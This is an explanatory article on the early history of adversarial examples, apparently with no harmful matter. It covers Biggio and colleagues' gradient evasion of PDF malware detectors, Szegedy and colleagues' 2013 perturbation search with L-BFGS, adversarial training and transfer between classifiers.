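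This search can go wrong in regions with little training data. Training puts few constraints on the score there, so the search may get stuck on a flat stretch where the classifier still labels the input malicious. An attacker who works from an estimate of the classifier has a further problem, because the estimate is least reliable in such regions. Biggio and colleagues therefore added a term that pulls the input towards known legitimate examples:

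minimise over x: g(x) − (λ/n) · Σ k((x − x_i)/h)

The sum runs over n legitimate examples x_i. The function k is close to 1 when x is near x_i and falls towards 0 as the distance grows, h sets how quickly it falls, and λ sets the strength of the pull. In the PDF tests, h was 10 and k was e^(−distance/10). A legitimate file at distance 5 contributed about 0.61 to the sum, and one at distance 50 contributed less than 0.01. This is called the mimicry term, after attacks that disguise malicious network traffic as normal traffic.

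### A 3 that becomes a 7

Biggio and colleagues first illustrated the attack on MNIST, with a linear SVM trained on just 100 digits to separate 3s from 7s. They measured distance with the ℓ1 norm and capped the total change at 5,000 grey levels on the 0–255 scale. That total allows an average change of about 6.4 levels across all 784 pixels, or a change from black to white in 19 of them.

Each step changed the image by 10 grey levels in total, so the change reached the allowed limit after 500 steps. Without the mimicry term, the SVM reliably labelled the final image "7", although it looked only slightly like one. With λ set to 10, the score fell more slowly and the final image looked like a mixture of a 3 and a 7. It is doubtful whether that second image still counts as a 3, so it may not meet the condition that the true label stays the same.

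The digits were presented as a toy example, with one picture and one classifier whose details the attacker knew completely. The main experiments were on PDF files.

### Malicious PDF files

The PDF detectors counted how often each of about 100 structural keywords appeared in a file. Biggio and colleagues used 500 malicious and 500 legitimate files, split them randomly into equal training and test sets, and averaged the results over five splits. They allowed the attacker to add keywords but not remove them, because removing an object from a PDF can corrupt the file, while adding one is easy. The limit d_max was therefore the most keywords the attacker could add, and it ranged from 0 to 50. They set each detector to flag 0.5% of legitimate files and measured how many malicious files it missed.

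Linear SVMs missed almost all the malicious files after 5 to 10 keyword additions. The gradient of a linear classifier is the same everywhere, so the attack kept adding the keyword with the largest weight, usually "/Linearized". The attack also evaded SVMs with an RBF kernel, but it needed more additions.

Neural networks with a single hidden layer at first seemed much harder to evade, because their scores were almost flat around many malicious files. The gradient there was close to zero, so the search could hardly start. Adding the mimicry term gave the search a direction, and the attack then succeeded much more often. Testing with only the plain gradient attack would have led to an overestimate of the networks' security, much as happened with defensive distillation three years later.

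The team also tested an attacker who knew the keywords and the type of classifier but had neither the trained model nor its training data. This attacker collected 100 other files, used the detector to label them, trained a substitute on those labels and designed evasions against the substitute. These evasions succeeded only slightly less often than those designed with full knowledge. In current terms, they transferred between models of the same type trained on different data.

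### How the paper on deep networks came about

Christian Szegedy, then a researcher at Google, said in Scale AI's *Christian Szegedy*, an interview with the company's founder, Alexandr Wang, that he discovered adversarial examples in 2011 and set them aside for "more than a year, or almost two years". He and his manager had planned a paper called "Blind Spots in Neural Networks", but he was "too lazy" to write it. Then Wojciech Zaremba, who became the second author, suggested combining the result with other people's findings in a joint paper on various intriguing properties. Some of the others withdrew because they did not think their results were interesting enough, which left a paper mostly about adversarial examples. Szegedy said that if he had known this would happen, he would have written it with only Zaremba, or by himself, and called it "Adversarial Examples".

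Szegedy was recalling this years later, and the public record of the work starts in December 2013. Another Google researcher, Drago Anguelov, partly supports his account. In Weights & Biases' *Drago Anguelov*, Anguelov recalls managing a team of four in which Szegedy and Dumitru Erhan, another of the seven authors, were experimenting with deep learning, but he does not confirm the year.

According to Biggio and Roli, Szegedy and colleagues wanted to see which features of an image a network relied on, not to break a security system. They looked for the smallest changes to an image that would alter its label. They expected the background or the structure of the object to change noticeably, but the changes were almost invisible.

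The paper's other finding concerned the meaning of individual units, the single numbers that a network computes in each layer. Researchers often interpreted a unit by finding the images that gave it the highest values. If those images all showed white flowers, for example, they took it to be a white-flower unit. Szegedy and colleagues did the same for random directions, which are arbitrary weighted combinations of a layer's units, and found that the sets of images seemed just as meaningful. They concluded that the information lies in the layer as a whole and not in separate units. The evidence depends on people judging what images have in common, and people are good at finding themes in random collections. The statistician Cosma Shalizi made this objection in 2014, citing an experiment in which people found themes such as "related to motel service" in random lists of words. He thought the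 objection weakened both the older claim that individual units are meaningful and the argument against that claim.

### Publication and reception

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* was posted online on 21 December 2013 and revised three times by 19 February 2014. It appeared at the 2014 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), then a new conference.

Early readers disagreed about what kind of result it was. Durusau (2014) reposted the abstract on his blog that October, adding "Gaming Neural Networks" to the title, which suggests he was thinking about misuse. Shalizi presented the paper to a reading group at Carnegie Mellon University on 13 November 2014 and treated it mainly as a puzzle about learning. In his slides, which he put online in 2019 as *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)*, he pointed out that the networks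 were not overfitting in any obvious sense, since they did well on new images from the same source. He concluded that the features people perceive must be very different from the ones a network uses, and asked what an adversarial example for humans would look like.

In December 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues published a faster way to make adversarial examples. They wrote that early explanations had blamed nonlinearity and overfitting, and argued instead that networks fail on these examples because they are too linear. A year earlier, some security researchers had hoped that nonlinearity would protect their detectors.

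Interest then grew quickly, and by late 2017 Biggio and Roli had counted more than 150 papers on the subject in two years. In 2024 the 2013 paper was runner-up for ICLR's first Test of Time award, which covered papers from 2013 and 2014. The programme chairs credited it with drawing attention to networks' vulnerability to small, almost imperceptible changes and with helping to start research on both attacks and defences (ICLR, 2024).

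### Who was first?

Biggio and Roli call it a misconception that research on adversarial machine learning began in 2014. They trace the field to work on spam in 2004 and describe the two 2013 papers as a "parallel discovery" that started from different premises. Biggio was the lead author of one of those papers and Roli a co-author, so they have an interest in the answer. But they credit Dalvi, Lowd and Meek with the earlier attacks, and the publication dates support their main point.

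Biggio and Roli's timeline dates the two papers by peer-reviewed publication, which puts their own in 2013 and the other in 2014, but the papers first appeared publicly about three months apart. If Szegedy remembers correctly, he had his result about two years before either paper appeared, but priority normally goes to whoever publishes first.

Biggio and colleagues published the general method first. Their 2013 paper has a gradient search, an explicit limit on distance and a substitute model for attackers who cannot see the real one. They attacked small neural networks as well as SVMs, and listed L-BFGS, the optimisation method that Szegedy and colleagues used, among the alternatives to gradient descent. According to the paper, the SVM in their MNIST test was linear, so *Wild Patterns* goes too far in describing the test's images as the first adversarial examples on those digits against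 nonlinear classifiers. The nonlinear classifiers in the paper were the PDF detectors.

The later paper was surprising because Szegedy and colleagues fooled deep networks that recognised photographs well, using changes people could barely see. The earlier experiments on PDF malware could not have shown this, because nobody expects a program that counts keywords to understand a PDF file, and a malware author does not need the altered file to look the same to a person. Szegedy and colleagues also showed that the same altered images often fooled networks with a different design or different training data, while Biggio and colleagues had tested transfer only between classifiers of the same type.

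The two papers also had different aims. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest perturbations that would cause an error because they were studying how sensitive networks are. Biggio and Roli argue that this is the wrong test for security, since a real attacker would use all the perturbation allowed to make the classifier as confident as possible in the wrong answer. They think the success of the 2013 paper led many people to assume that adversarial perturbations have to be as small as possible.

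It is fairest to credit Biggio and colleagues as the first to publish gradient attacks on nonlinear classifiers under a distance limit, and Szegedy and colleagues as the first to publish that accurate deep networks fail under nearly invisible changes. At the time, readers of one paper did not necessarily know of the other. In his notes of November 2014, Shalizi wondered whether other kinds of classifier had the same weakness and suggested that someone try the attack on a support vector machine, an experiment Biggio and colleagues had presented 14 months earlier.

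## How did the 2013 paper search for perturbations?

Szegedy and colleagues chose a wrong label for an image and looked for the nearest image that the network would give that label. With x for the image, l for the chosen label and r for the change, the problem is:

minimise over r: ‖r‖_2
subject to: label(x + r) = l, and every value of x + r lies in [0, 1]

They write D(x, l) for the resulting image, x + r. If the network already gives x the label l, D(x, l) is x itself, so only other labels are of interest. If several images are equally close to x, D(x, l) can be any of them.

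Nobody knows how to solve this problem exactly for a large network, so Szegedy and colleagues solved an easier one that gives an approximate answer.

### Why the exact answer is hard to find

A search can't use the condition label(x + r) = l to choose a direction, because the label stays the same until the image crosses a decision boundary. Carlini and Wagner call the condition highly non-linear and say existing algorithms have difficulty with it.

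The set of images that meet the condition can also be non-convex, which makes the nearest one harder to find. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. For a linear classifier, the images with one chosen label form a convex set, but *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images* (Tabacof and Valle, 2015) shows that the problem is non-convex if the attacker will accept any wrong label. A deep network has curved boundaries, so fixing the label doesn't make the problem convex.

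Exact methods exist for very small networks. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) used a program called Reluplex, which either proves that no image within a given distance gets the wrong label or returns one that does. They narrowed down the minimum distance by repeating the test at different distances. This is difficult because each unit in their network either outputs zero or passes its input on, and a proof has to cover every combination that can occur. Their MNIST network had 72 such units, which allow up to 2^72 combinations, about 5 billion trillion.

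Reluplex ran 90 searches on this network, one for each of the nine wrong labels of ten digit images. It finished 38 of them within the time limit under the ℓ∞ norm and six under ℓ1. The general problem is NP-complete, and at the time the method could handle only a few hundred units. AlexNet, one of the networks in the 2013 paper, has hundreds of thousands of units.

### A penalty in place of the condition

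The easier problem drops the condition on the label and adds the loss to the quantity being minimised:

minimise over r: c·|r| + loss(x + r, l)
subject to: every value of x + r lies in [0, 1]

The loss here falls as the network gives the chosen label l a higher probability. Unlike the label, it changes smoothly, so it has a gradient. The constant c is positive and sets how much each unit of length adds to the total. The paper doesn't specify the norm in this formula, but Carlini and Wagner take it to be the squared ℓ2 length.

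Szegedy and colleagues minimised this total with L-BFGS (limited-memory Broyden–Fletcher–Goldfarb–Shanno). Plain gradient descent uses only the slope at the current point. L-BFGS also estimates the curvature, or how the slope changes between points, which helps it choose the direction and length of each step. A complete record of the curvature needs a number for every pair of inputs, or about 21 billion numbers for the ImageNet network that Tabacof and Valle attacked, which has 146,523 input values. L-BFGS instead estimates the curvature from its last few steps and the change in slope over each, and stores only those. Tabacof and Valle kept 15 steps, or about 4.4 million numbers, and allowed at most 150 iterations per run.

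They point out that this kind of method suits an attack better than training, because an attack only has to solve for the values in one image, while training can mean adjusting hundreds of millions of weights.

Standard L-BFGS lets its variables take any value, but a pixel has to stay between 0 and 1. The box-constrained version enforces such limits. Byrd, Lu and Nocedal developed it in *A Limited-Memory Algorithm for Bound-Constrained Optimization*. It combines the L-BFGS estimate of curvature with gradient projection, which follows the slope downhill and stops each variable at its limit.

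### A two-pixel example

Suppose a linear classifier computes the score 3x_1 + 4x_2 − 3 from an image's two pixel values, x_1 and x_2. It labels the image "light" if the score is positive and "dark" if it is negative. The image (0.6, 0.4) has a score of 1.8 + 1.6 − 3 = 0.4, so its label is "light".

The score falls fastest in the direction opposite to the weights (3, 4), whose length is √(3² + 4²) = 5. Moving one unit in that direction lowers the score by 5, so the boundary is 0.4/5 = 0.08 away. The shortest perturbation that reaches it is

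r = −0.08 × (3/5, 4/5) = (−0.048, −0.064)

The altered image is (0.552, 0.336), and its score is 1.656 + 1.344 − 3 = 0. Any further movement in the same direction makes the label "dark".

The penalty method should come close to this answer. If the classifier turns its score s into a probability with the softmax, taking 0 as the score for "dark", the loss for "dark" is ln(1 + e^s). After a move of length t towards the boundary, the total is

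c·t + ln(1 + e^(0.4 − 5t))

The table shows the perturbation that minimises the total for five values of c.

| c | Length of r | Score of x + r | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0.40 | light |
| 2.7 | 0.048 | 0.16 | light |
| 2.4 | 0.096 | −0.08 | dark |
| 1 | 0.357 | −1.39 | dark |
| 0.1 | 0.721 | −3.00 | dark |

When c is 3, moving the image adds more to the first term than it removes from the loss, so the best perturbation is zero. When c is 2.7, the image moves but doesn't reach the boundary. The label changes once c drops below 2.5. When c is 0.1, length hardly matters, and the search turns both pixels completely black, which changes the label but makes the perturbation nine times as long as it needs to be.

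### The largest c that works

Szegedy and colleagues write that they searched for "the minimum c > 0" at which the network gives x + r the label l. This is backwards, because in their formula the largest c that still succeeds gives the least distortion. In the two-pixel example, every positive c below 2.5 succeeds, so there is no smallest one, and values near zero give the black image. The least distortion comes from a c just under 2.5.

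This is true of any classifier and any loss. Let r_1 be the best perturbation for c_1, and r_2 the best for a larger constant c_2. Each does at least as well as the other at its own constant:

c_1|r_1| + loss_1 ≤ c_1|r_2| + loss_2
c_2|r_2| + loss_2 ≤ c_2|r_1| + loss_1

Adding the two lines and cancelling the losses gives (c_2 − c_1)(|r_2| − |r_1|) ≤ 0. Since c_2 is larger than c_1, r_2 can't be longer than r_1, so raising c never lengthens the best perturbation.

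Carlini and Wagner's restatement of the method agrees with this. They leave c on the distance term, but they describe the search as finding the c that gives an adversarial example at minimum distance, and don't mention the smallest c. In their own attack, the constant multiplies the loss, and they recommend the smallest value that works. Tabacof and Valle make the same choice. The two versions are equivalent, because dividing the total by c gives |r| + (1/c)·loss. If C stands for 1/c, the smallest successful C corresponds to the largest successful c.

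Szegedy and colleagues may have been thinking of a formula with the constant on the other term when they wrote the sentence. The mistake is probably only in the text, since a search that drove c towards zero would have produced conspicuous changes to the images, and theirs were hard to see. The formula with c on the norm still appears in later work, for example in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review of the field.

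The 2013 paper says only that it used a line search to find c. Tabacof and Valle spell out a procedure, with C on the loss:

1. Start from a very small C and keep doubling it until the network gives x + r the chosen label.
2. Take the interval from 0 to that C and try its midpoint. C = 0 always fails, because the best perturbation is then zero.
3. Replace one end of the interval with the midpoint, depending on the result, and repeat until the interval is narrow enough.

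In the two-pixel example, the threshold is C = 1/2.5 = 0.4. If the doubling starts from 0.03, it first succeeds at 0.48. The next five trials are 0.24, 0.36, 0.42, 0.39 and 0.405. The last trial succeeds with a perturbation of length 0.085, close to the true minimum of 0.08.

Each trial requires a complete run of L-BFGS, so the attack is slow. Tabacof and Valle save some time by starting each run from the last successful perturbation.

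### How close the search comes

According to Szegedy and colleagues, the penalty method would find D(x, l) exactly if the loss were convex, meaning that its graph curves upwards like a bowl. This claim holds in the two-pixel example. With three or more classes, the method may not be exact, because the loss for l also falls when the image moves away from a third class that never had the highest score. Part of the perturbation can be spent on that movement, leaving x + r slightly farther from x than necessary.

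The larger problem is that a network's loss is not convex. It can have many local minima, and L-BFGS may stop at one that is not the lowest. The proof about c assumes that the search finds the best perturbation for each constant, so it guarantees nothing about the perturbations L-BFGS finds.

Carlini and Wagner measured how much the choice of constant matters for their own attack on MNIST. The attack rarely succeeded with a constant below 0.1. It always succeeded with a constant above 1, but the perturbations became longer. In 70% of cases, the smallest successful constant gave a perturbation within 5% of the best one found at any constant, and in 98% of cases it gave one within 30%.

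They also compared seven ways of measuring progress towards the chosen label. Cross-entropy, the usual choice in earlier attacks, did poorly. Another measure used the gap between the chosen label's score and the highest score among the other labels. For wrong labels picked at random, both measures succeeded every time, but the perturbations had an average ℓ2 length of 4.35 with cross-entropy and 3.47 with the gap-based measure.

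Even Carlini and Wagner's better attack misses the true minimum. In the 38 ℓ∞ searches that Reluplex finished, the attack found an average distance of 0.042, while the proven minimum averaged 0.038. In many individual cases the gap was 30% or 40%. Carlini and colleagues found that after a small step towards the true minimum, the attack would continue towards it, while random steps made little difference. The distances in the 2013 paper are therefore upper bounds, and the networks were probably somewhat more sensitive than the paper reports.

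### Hard negatives

Szegedy and colleagues compare their search to hard-negative mining, a standard technique in object detection. A person detector, for example, slides a window over a picture at many positions and sizes, and decides whether each window contains a person. Every window in a picture without people is a negative example, so a few thousand pictures supply far more negatives than a computer can use at once. Most of them, such as patches of sky, are so easy to classify that the detector learns nothing from them.

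Felzenszwalb, McAllester and Ramanan (2008), in *A Discriminatively Trained, Multiscale, Deformable Part Model*, the work that Szegedy and colleagues cite, began with the positive examples and a random set of negatives, and then repeated three steps:

1. Train the detector on the current set.
2. Discard the easy examples, which the detector gets right by a comfortable margin.
3. Search the pictures without the object for windows that nevertheless score highly, and add as many as fit in memory.

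Felzenszwalb and colleagues updated each model ten times in this way. They also proved that an idealised form of the procedure produces the same detector as training on all the negatives, as long as the hard examples fit in memory.

Deep-learning researchers already enlarged their training sets with altered copies of each picture, for example by shifting it slightly. Szegedy and colleagues considered this inefficient because the copies of one picture closely resemble each other and come from the same distribution throughout training, whatever the network has learned. The search for perturbations instead uses the network's current weights to find nearby images that the network misclassifies.

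In the two-pixel example, changing each pixel at random by either +0.06 or −0.06 gives four possible images, and only the one with both pixels darkened gets the wrong label. The search moves directly towards that image. Goodfellow and colleagues later also compared random noise with adversarial perturbations, describing adversarial training as hard-example mining among noisy copies of an image. They found that training on random noise left a network about as easy to fool as before.

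The analogy is limited because Felzenszwalb and colleagues picked their hard examples from real photographs that people had already labelled, while the 2013 search creates new images that are unlikely to occur naturally. Each new image keeps the label of its original, on the assumption that the true class hasn't changed. The paper's term for these images, "adversarial negatives", is also a little misleading, because a negative in object detection contains no object and these images still do.

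### Training on the altered images

If the altered images work like hard negatives, adding them to the training set should improve the network. Szegedy and colleagues tried this early form of adversarial training on MNIST, using a network with two hidden layers of 100 units each and ten outputs. They mixed a pool of adversarial examples into the original training set and continually replaced a random part of the pool with new examples made against the current network.

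The networks were also trained with weight decay, which penalises large weights. They were trained without dropout, which switches off random units during training so that the network doesn't rely too much on any of them. The error rates are for unmodified test digits.

| Training method | Test error | Mistakes in 10,000 digits |
|---|---|---|
| weight decay alone | 1.6% | about 160 |
| carefully applied dropout | about 1.3% | about 130 |
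| weight decay and adversarial examples | below 1.2% | under 120 |

The retrained network misclassified about 40 fewer digits than the one trained with weight decay alone, which is probably more than luck. The advantage over dropout is much less certain, because a network that makes about 120 mistakes on one set of 10,000 digits could easily make ten more or fewer on another. Szegedy and colleagues call the evidence preliminary. They also don't report whether the retrained network was any harder to fool, so the experiment supports a claim about ordinary accuracy, not robustness.

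Szegedy and colleagues reduced test error only when they generated adversarial examples for the outputs of each layer as well as for the images. The first hidden layer, for instance, turns an image into 100 numbers. A search can look for a small change to those numbers that makes the rest of the network choose the wrong label, and training can then adjust the layers above to choose the right one. The researchers kept a separate pool of examples for each layer and alternated between the pools. Perturbing the higher layers seemed to help considerably more than perturbing the lower layers or the image.

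A perturbed list of hidden values may not correspond to any image, so perturbations of hidden layers are not adversarial perturbations of images. The benefit may also have depended on the type of network. Goodfellow and colleagues note that this one used sigmoid units, whose outputs can't go above 1. In their own later tests, perturbing the hidden layers of networks with unbounded units during training led to very large hidden values, so a change of fixed size hardly mattered. For those networks, they found that perturbing only the image usually worked better.

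The search was slow, which limited what researchers could learn from training on adversarial examples. Each new example required a series of L-BFGS runs, and the pool of examples needed constant replacement because the network kept changing. Goodfellow and colleagues give this as part of the reason nobody had shown that this training could beat dropout on a leading benchmark. Their faster attack, published in December 2014, made larger experiments practical.

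## What did the 2013 experiments show?

The search found an adversarial perturbation for every image that Szegedy and colleagues tried, on three different kinds of network. In photographs, pixel values changed by less than two grey levels on average. Networks not used in the search also misclassified some of the perturbed handwritten digits, at rates that depended heavily on the size of the perturbation.

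Szegedy and colleagues reported that, for MNIST networks, AlexNet and a car detector, they could find an adversarial example for every image. Their tables of measurements cover only MNIST networks without convolutional layers (layers that slide the same small filters across the whole picture). They had no results yet for convolutional networks on MNIST, but wrote that their first qualitative experiments with AlexNet, which is convolutional, gave them reason to believe that such networks "may behave similarly".

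### The networks

The tables cover six MNIST classifiers. Three are linear softmax classifiers that differ only in weight decay. The penalty is λ times the sum of the squared weights, divided by the number of units in the layer, and λ is 0.0001, 0.01 or 1. The largest value is deliberately extreme, to test whether perturbations still exist when the weights are this small.

Two more classifiers each have two hidden layers of sigmoid units, one with 100 units per layer and the other with 200. The sixth uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input while keeping most of its units inactive. The autoencoder's 400 units feed a softmax classifier, and Szegedy and colleagues kept the autoencoder fixed while training that classifier.

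Szegedy and colleagues built the car detector on a large network they call QuocNet, after Quoc Le, the first author of the paper that described it. QuocNet had learned from about ten million unlabelled YouTube images. They trained a classifier on its last layer to distinguish cars from everything else, and left the rest of the network unchanged. They show randomly chosen pictures that the detector recognises as cars, next to altered versions that it misses. They don't report the average size of these changes or the number of pictures, so the experiment shows that the effect exists in such a network but not how strong it is.

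### How large the changes were

For each MNIST classifier, Szegedy and colleagues report the average RMS distortion needed to reduce its accuracy on the training images to 0%. The last column gives this distortion on the 8-bit scale.

| Classifier | Test error | Average RMS distortion | In grey levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, λ = 0.0001 | 7.4% | 0.062 | 16 |
| Linear, λ = 0.01 | 9.4% | 0.1 | 26 |
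| Linear, λ = 1 | 20% | 0.14 | 36 |
| Sigmoid, 100 units per layer | 1.64% | 0.058 | 15 |
| Sigmoid, 200 units per layer | 1.54% | 0.065 | 17 |
| Autoencoder | 1.9% | 0.086 | 22 |

Stronger weight decay made the linear models harder to fool, but also much less accurate. The sigmoid networks made about a fifth as many test errors as the best linear model, but were about as easy to fool. A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that people had often interpreted adversarial examples as a flaw specific to deep networks, even though linear classifiers have the same problem.

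For AlexNet, Szegedy and colleagues show altered photographs that the network labels "ostrich", whatever the original showed. They chose the photographs at random and discarded none afterwards. The average RMS distortion over 64 examples was 0.006508. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this is

0.006508 × 255 ≈ 1.7 grey levels

The 2013 paper states the 0-to-1 pixel scale only for its MNIST measurements. The same scale very probably applies to the AlexNet measurements, because the paper's search keeps every pixel value between 0 and 1. On a scale of 0 to 255, the average change would be less than a hundredth of a grey level, which is hard to believe.

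Some values may change by much more than this average. The searches were also targeted, and an untargeted change would usually be smaller.

The perturbations of photographs were about as long in ℓ2 norm as those of digits, but spread over far more values. The smallest MNIST figure corresponds to a length of 0.058 × √784 = 0.058 × 28, or about 1.6. AlexNet's length is about 2.5, which falls within the MNIST range of 1.6 to 3.9. AlexNet was therefore not necessarily nine times as fragile, even though its figure is about a ninth of the smallest MNIST figure.

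Szegedy and colleagues describe their adversarial examples for all three kinds of network as "visually hard to distinguish" from the original images. Goodfellow and colleagues, in a later summary, are more careful and write that people could not see the differences "on some datasets, such as ImageNet".

### Random changes of the same size

Szegedy and colleagues added Gaussian noise to test whether any change of this size would have confused the networks. Gaussian noise changes each pixel independently by a random amount drawn from a bell curve. Its standard deviation is roughly its RMS distortion, so its size is comparable to that of the adversarial perturbations. The table shows the error on training images.

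| Classifier | No noise | Noise of 0.1 | Noise of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, λ = 0.0001 | 6.7% | 5.0% | 15.6% |
| Linear, λ = 0.01 | 10% | 10.1% | 11.3% |
| Linear, λ = 1 | 21.2% | 18.3% | 22.7% |
| Sigmoid, 100 units per layer | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| Sigmoid, 200 units per layer | 0% | 0% | 4.3% |
| Autoencoder | 0.57% | 0.8% | 3.1% |

Perturbations of about 0.06, chosen to cause errors, fooled the sigmoid networks every time, while random noise of 0.1 caused no mistakes. Even random noise about five times as large as the chosen perturbations caused errors on no more than 5% of the images.

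Szegedy and colleagues also show digits with noise of standard deviation 1, equal to the full range from black to white. These digits are hardly readable, yet the accuracy on them was 51%. If the noisy values were clipped to the range from 0 to 1, the RMS distortion would be only about 0.5, still about eight times the size of the chosen perturbations.

Shalizi's *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)* mistakenly give the noise level for the 51% accuracy as 0.1 instead of 1, which makes the classifiers seem ten times as sensitive to noise as they were. Shalizi concluded that the structure of the change must matter as well as its size, and the correct figure strengthens his argument.

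The 2013 paper has no such comparison for photographs. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) later made one, using five newer ImageNet networks and 100 photographs that all five labelled correctly. When noise was added with an RMS distortion of 4.9 grey levels, about three times the AlexNet average, each network was still right at least 97% of the time.

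### Do the perturbations work on other networks?

Szegedy and colleagues next tested the altered training images for each MNIST classifier (the source) on the other five. Each column of the table shows the percentage of images that one tested classifier got wrong, and the top row gives its error on the unaltered images.

| Source (RMS distortion) | Linear 0.0001 | Linear 0.01 | Linear 1 | Sigmoid 100 | Sigmoid 200 | Autoencoder |
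|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | 6.7 | 10 | 21.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.57 |
| Linear 0.0001 (0.062) | 100 | 11.7 | 22.7 | 2 | 3.9 | 2.7 |
| Linear 0.01 (0.1) | 87.1 | 100 | 35.2 | 35.9 | 27.3 | 9.8 |
| Linear 1 (0.14) | 71.9 | 76.2 | 100 | 48.1 | 47 | 34.4 |
| Sigmoid 100 (0.058) | 28.9 | 13.7 | 21.1 | 100 | 6.6 | 2 |
| Sigmoid 200 (0.065) | 38.2 | 14 | 23.8 | 20.3 | 100 | 2.7 |
| Autoencoder (0.086) | 23.4 | 16 | 24.8 | 9.4 | 6.6 | 100 |

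These are total error rates, so they include images that the tested classifier already got wrong. This matters most for the linear model with λ = 1, which gets 21.2% wrong with no perturbation. Perturbations from four of the five other sources give it similar error rates, between 21.1% and 24.8%. Only the perturbations made for the linear model with λ = 0.01 clearly transfer to it, raising its error rate to 35.2%.

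The figures are also less precise than they look. Nearly all the transfer rates are multiples of 1/256 after rounding. For example, 11.7% is 30/256 and 87.1% is 223/256. The rates probably come from a sample of 256 images, although the 2013 paper describes the distortions as those needed for the whole training set. In a sample of that size, a true error rate of 21% could easily be measured as anything from 16% to 26%. This variation would also explain why noise of 0.1 seems to reduce the errors of two linear models.

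The results for the sigmoid networks are easier to interpret because these networks make no errors on the unaltered images. Perturbations made for the larger network cause errors in the smaller one 20.3% of the time, and those made for the smaller network cause errors in the larger one 6.6% of the time. So most perturbations fail to transfer between two similar, accurate networks. But random noise of 0.1, which is larger than either set of perturbations, causes no errors in either network.

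Comparing rows is risky because each source has its own distortion. The perturbations for the linear model with λ = 1 transfer best, to between 34% and 76% of images, but they are more than twice as large as those for the sigmoid networks. Size can't be the whole explanation, since noise of 0.3 is twice as large as the λ = 1 perturbations but gives the smaller sigmoid network only 5% errors, compared with 48.1% for those perturbations. The autoencoder's perturbations are larger than those for the sigmoid networks, but they don't transfer better overall.

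The autoencoder was the hardest classifier to fool with perturbations from other sources, though Szegedy and colleagues note that it was "not fully immune". They conclude more generally that adversarial examples "tend to stay hard" for models trained with different settings. That wording is fair as a comparison with random noise, but it suggests higher error rates than the sigmoid networks show.

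Low transfer rates are not surprising, because the search is designed to find an image only just across the source network's boundary. If another network's boundary is even slightly farther away in that direction, the perturbation does not fool that network.

### Training on separate halves of the data

All six classifiers had learned from the same digits, so the transfer might have come from peculiarities of that training set. To test this, Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 MNIST training images into two halves and trained three sigmoid networks:

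- **Network A:** two hidden layers of 100 units, trained on the first half
- **Network B:** hidden layers of 123 and 456 units, trained on the first half
- **Network C:** the same design as A, trained on the second half

Each network misclassified no images in its own half of the training set and between 2% and 2.1% of the test images. This time the researchers perturbed test images, which none of the networks had seen. They measured transfer with the perturbations at their original size, about 0.06, and again after enlarging each one to 0.1.

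| Source | Tested on | Training data | Error at about 0.06 | Error at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | same half | 26.2% | 98% |
| B | A | same half | 6.25% | 96% |
| A | C | different halves | 5.9% | 43% |
| C | A | different halves | 8.2% | 27% |
| B | C | different halves | 5.1% | 22% |
| C | B | different halves | 8.2% | 50% |
| Random noise | all three | – | 2.2–2.6% | 2.6–2.8% |

At their original size, perturbations made for A gave C an error rate of 5.9%, compared with its ordinary test error of 2.1%. This is a small increase, from five images out of 256 to about 15. Enlarging the perturbations raised the rate to 43%, while random noise of the same size gave only 2.7%. The enlarged perturbations are therefore much stronger evidence that transfer doesn't depend on shared training images.

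Perturbations still transferred much more often between networks trained on the same images. At a perturbation size of 0.1, nearly all of them transferred between A and B, which differ in design but share training data. Between A and C, which share a design but not training data, the rates were 43% and 27%. Szegedy and colleagues acknowledge that the perturbations lose much of their effect on a network with different training data. Both halves of the data also came from a single collection of digits, so the experiment doesn't show how well perturbations transfer between networks trained on data from different sources.

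The 2013 paper has two slips in its account of the enlargement. It gives the enlarged image as

x + 0.1 · (x′ − x) / ‖x′ − x‖_2

where x′ is the original adversarial example. Read literally, this makes the ℓ2 length of the perturbation 0.1. The RMS distortion would then be 0.1/28, or about 0.0036, and the formula would shrink the perturbation to about a seventeenth of its size. The formula fits the reported values only if the norm means the RMS distortion. The paper also describes the change from 0.06 to 0.1 as an increase of 40%. It is an increase of about 67%, and the 40% is probably the difference as a share of the larger number. Neither slip affects the error rates.

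### Other kinds of classifier

Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, tested transfer on MNIST much more widely, using five kinds of classifier: neural networks, logistic regression (a linear model much like those in the 2013 paper), support vector machines, decision trees and nearest neighbours (which gives an image the label of the most similar training images). Their neural networks had convolutional layers, unlike those in the 2013 tables.

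They trained five models of each kind on separate sets of 10,000 digits. Perturbations transferred between logistic regression models at rates above 94%, and between neural networks at rates of at least 49%. These perturbations were much larger than those of 2013. The ℓ∞ budget for the neural networks was 0.3, which allows up to five times the RMS distortion of the 2013 perturbations for sigmoid networks.

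Papernot and colleagues also tested transfer between different kinds of classifier, all trained on the same 50,000 digits. Support vector machines misclassified 91.43% of the images made to fool logistic regression, and decision trees misclassified 87.42%. Neural networks were the hardest to fool, with error rates from 0.82% to 38.27%. As in the 2013 table, these error rates are not all comparable, because the perturbations made for decision trees were only about a tenth as large as the rest.

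In a black-box attack, Papernot and colleagues sent 800 queries to a classifier hosted by Amazon and used its answers to train a logistic regression substitute. Perturbations designed for the substitute made the Amazon classifier misclassify 96.19% of the inputs, and the same method made a classifier hosted by Google misclassify 88.94%. Liu and colleagues point out that in this line of work the attackers controlled the hosted models' training data, which a real attacker often could not do.

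### Photographs need larger changes

Liu and colleagues tested transfer with the five ImageNet networks from their noise experiment, which were three versions of ResNet, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. Every network labelled all 100 original photographs correctly, so any error on the perturbed versions came from the perturbation. They used a gradient search with no penalty on distance and controlled the size of the perturbation through the step length. The table shows how often networks not used in the search still labelled the perturbed photographs correctly.

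| Change to the photographs | RMS distortion in grey levels | Other networks still correct |
|---|---|---|
| Small perturbation for one network | 1.2–1.6 | 84–100% |
| Large perturbation for one network | about 23 | 5–39% |
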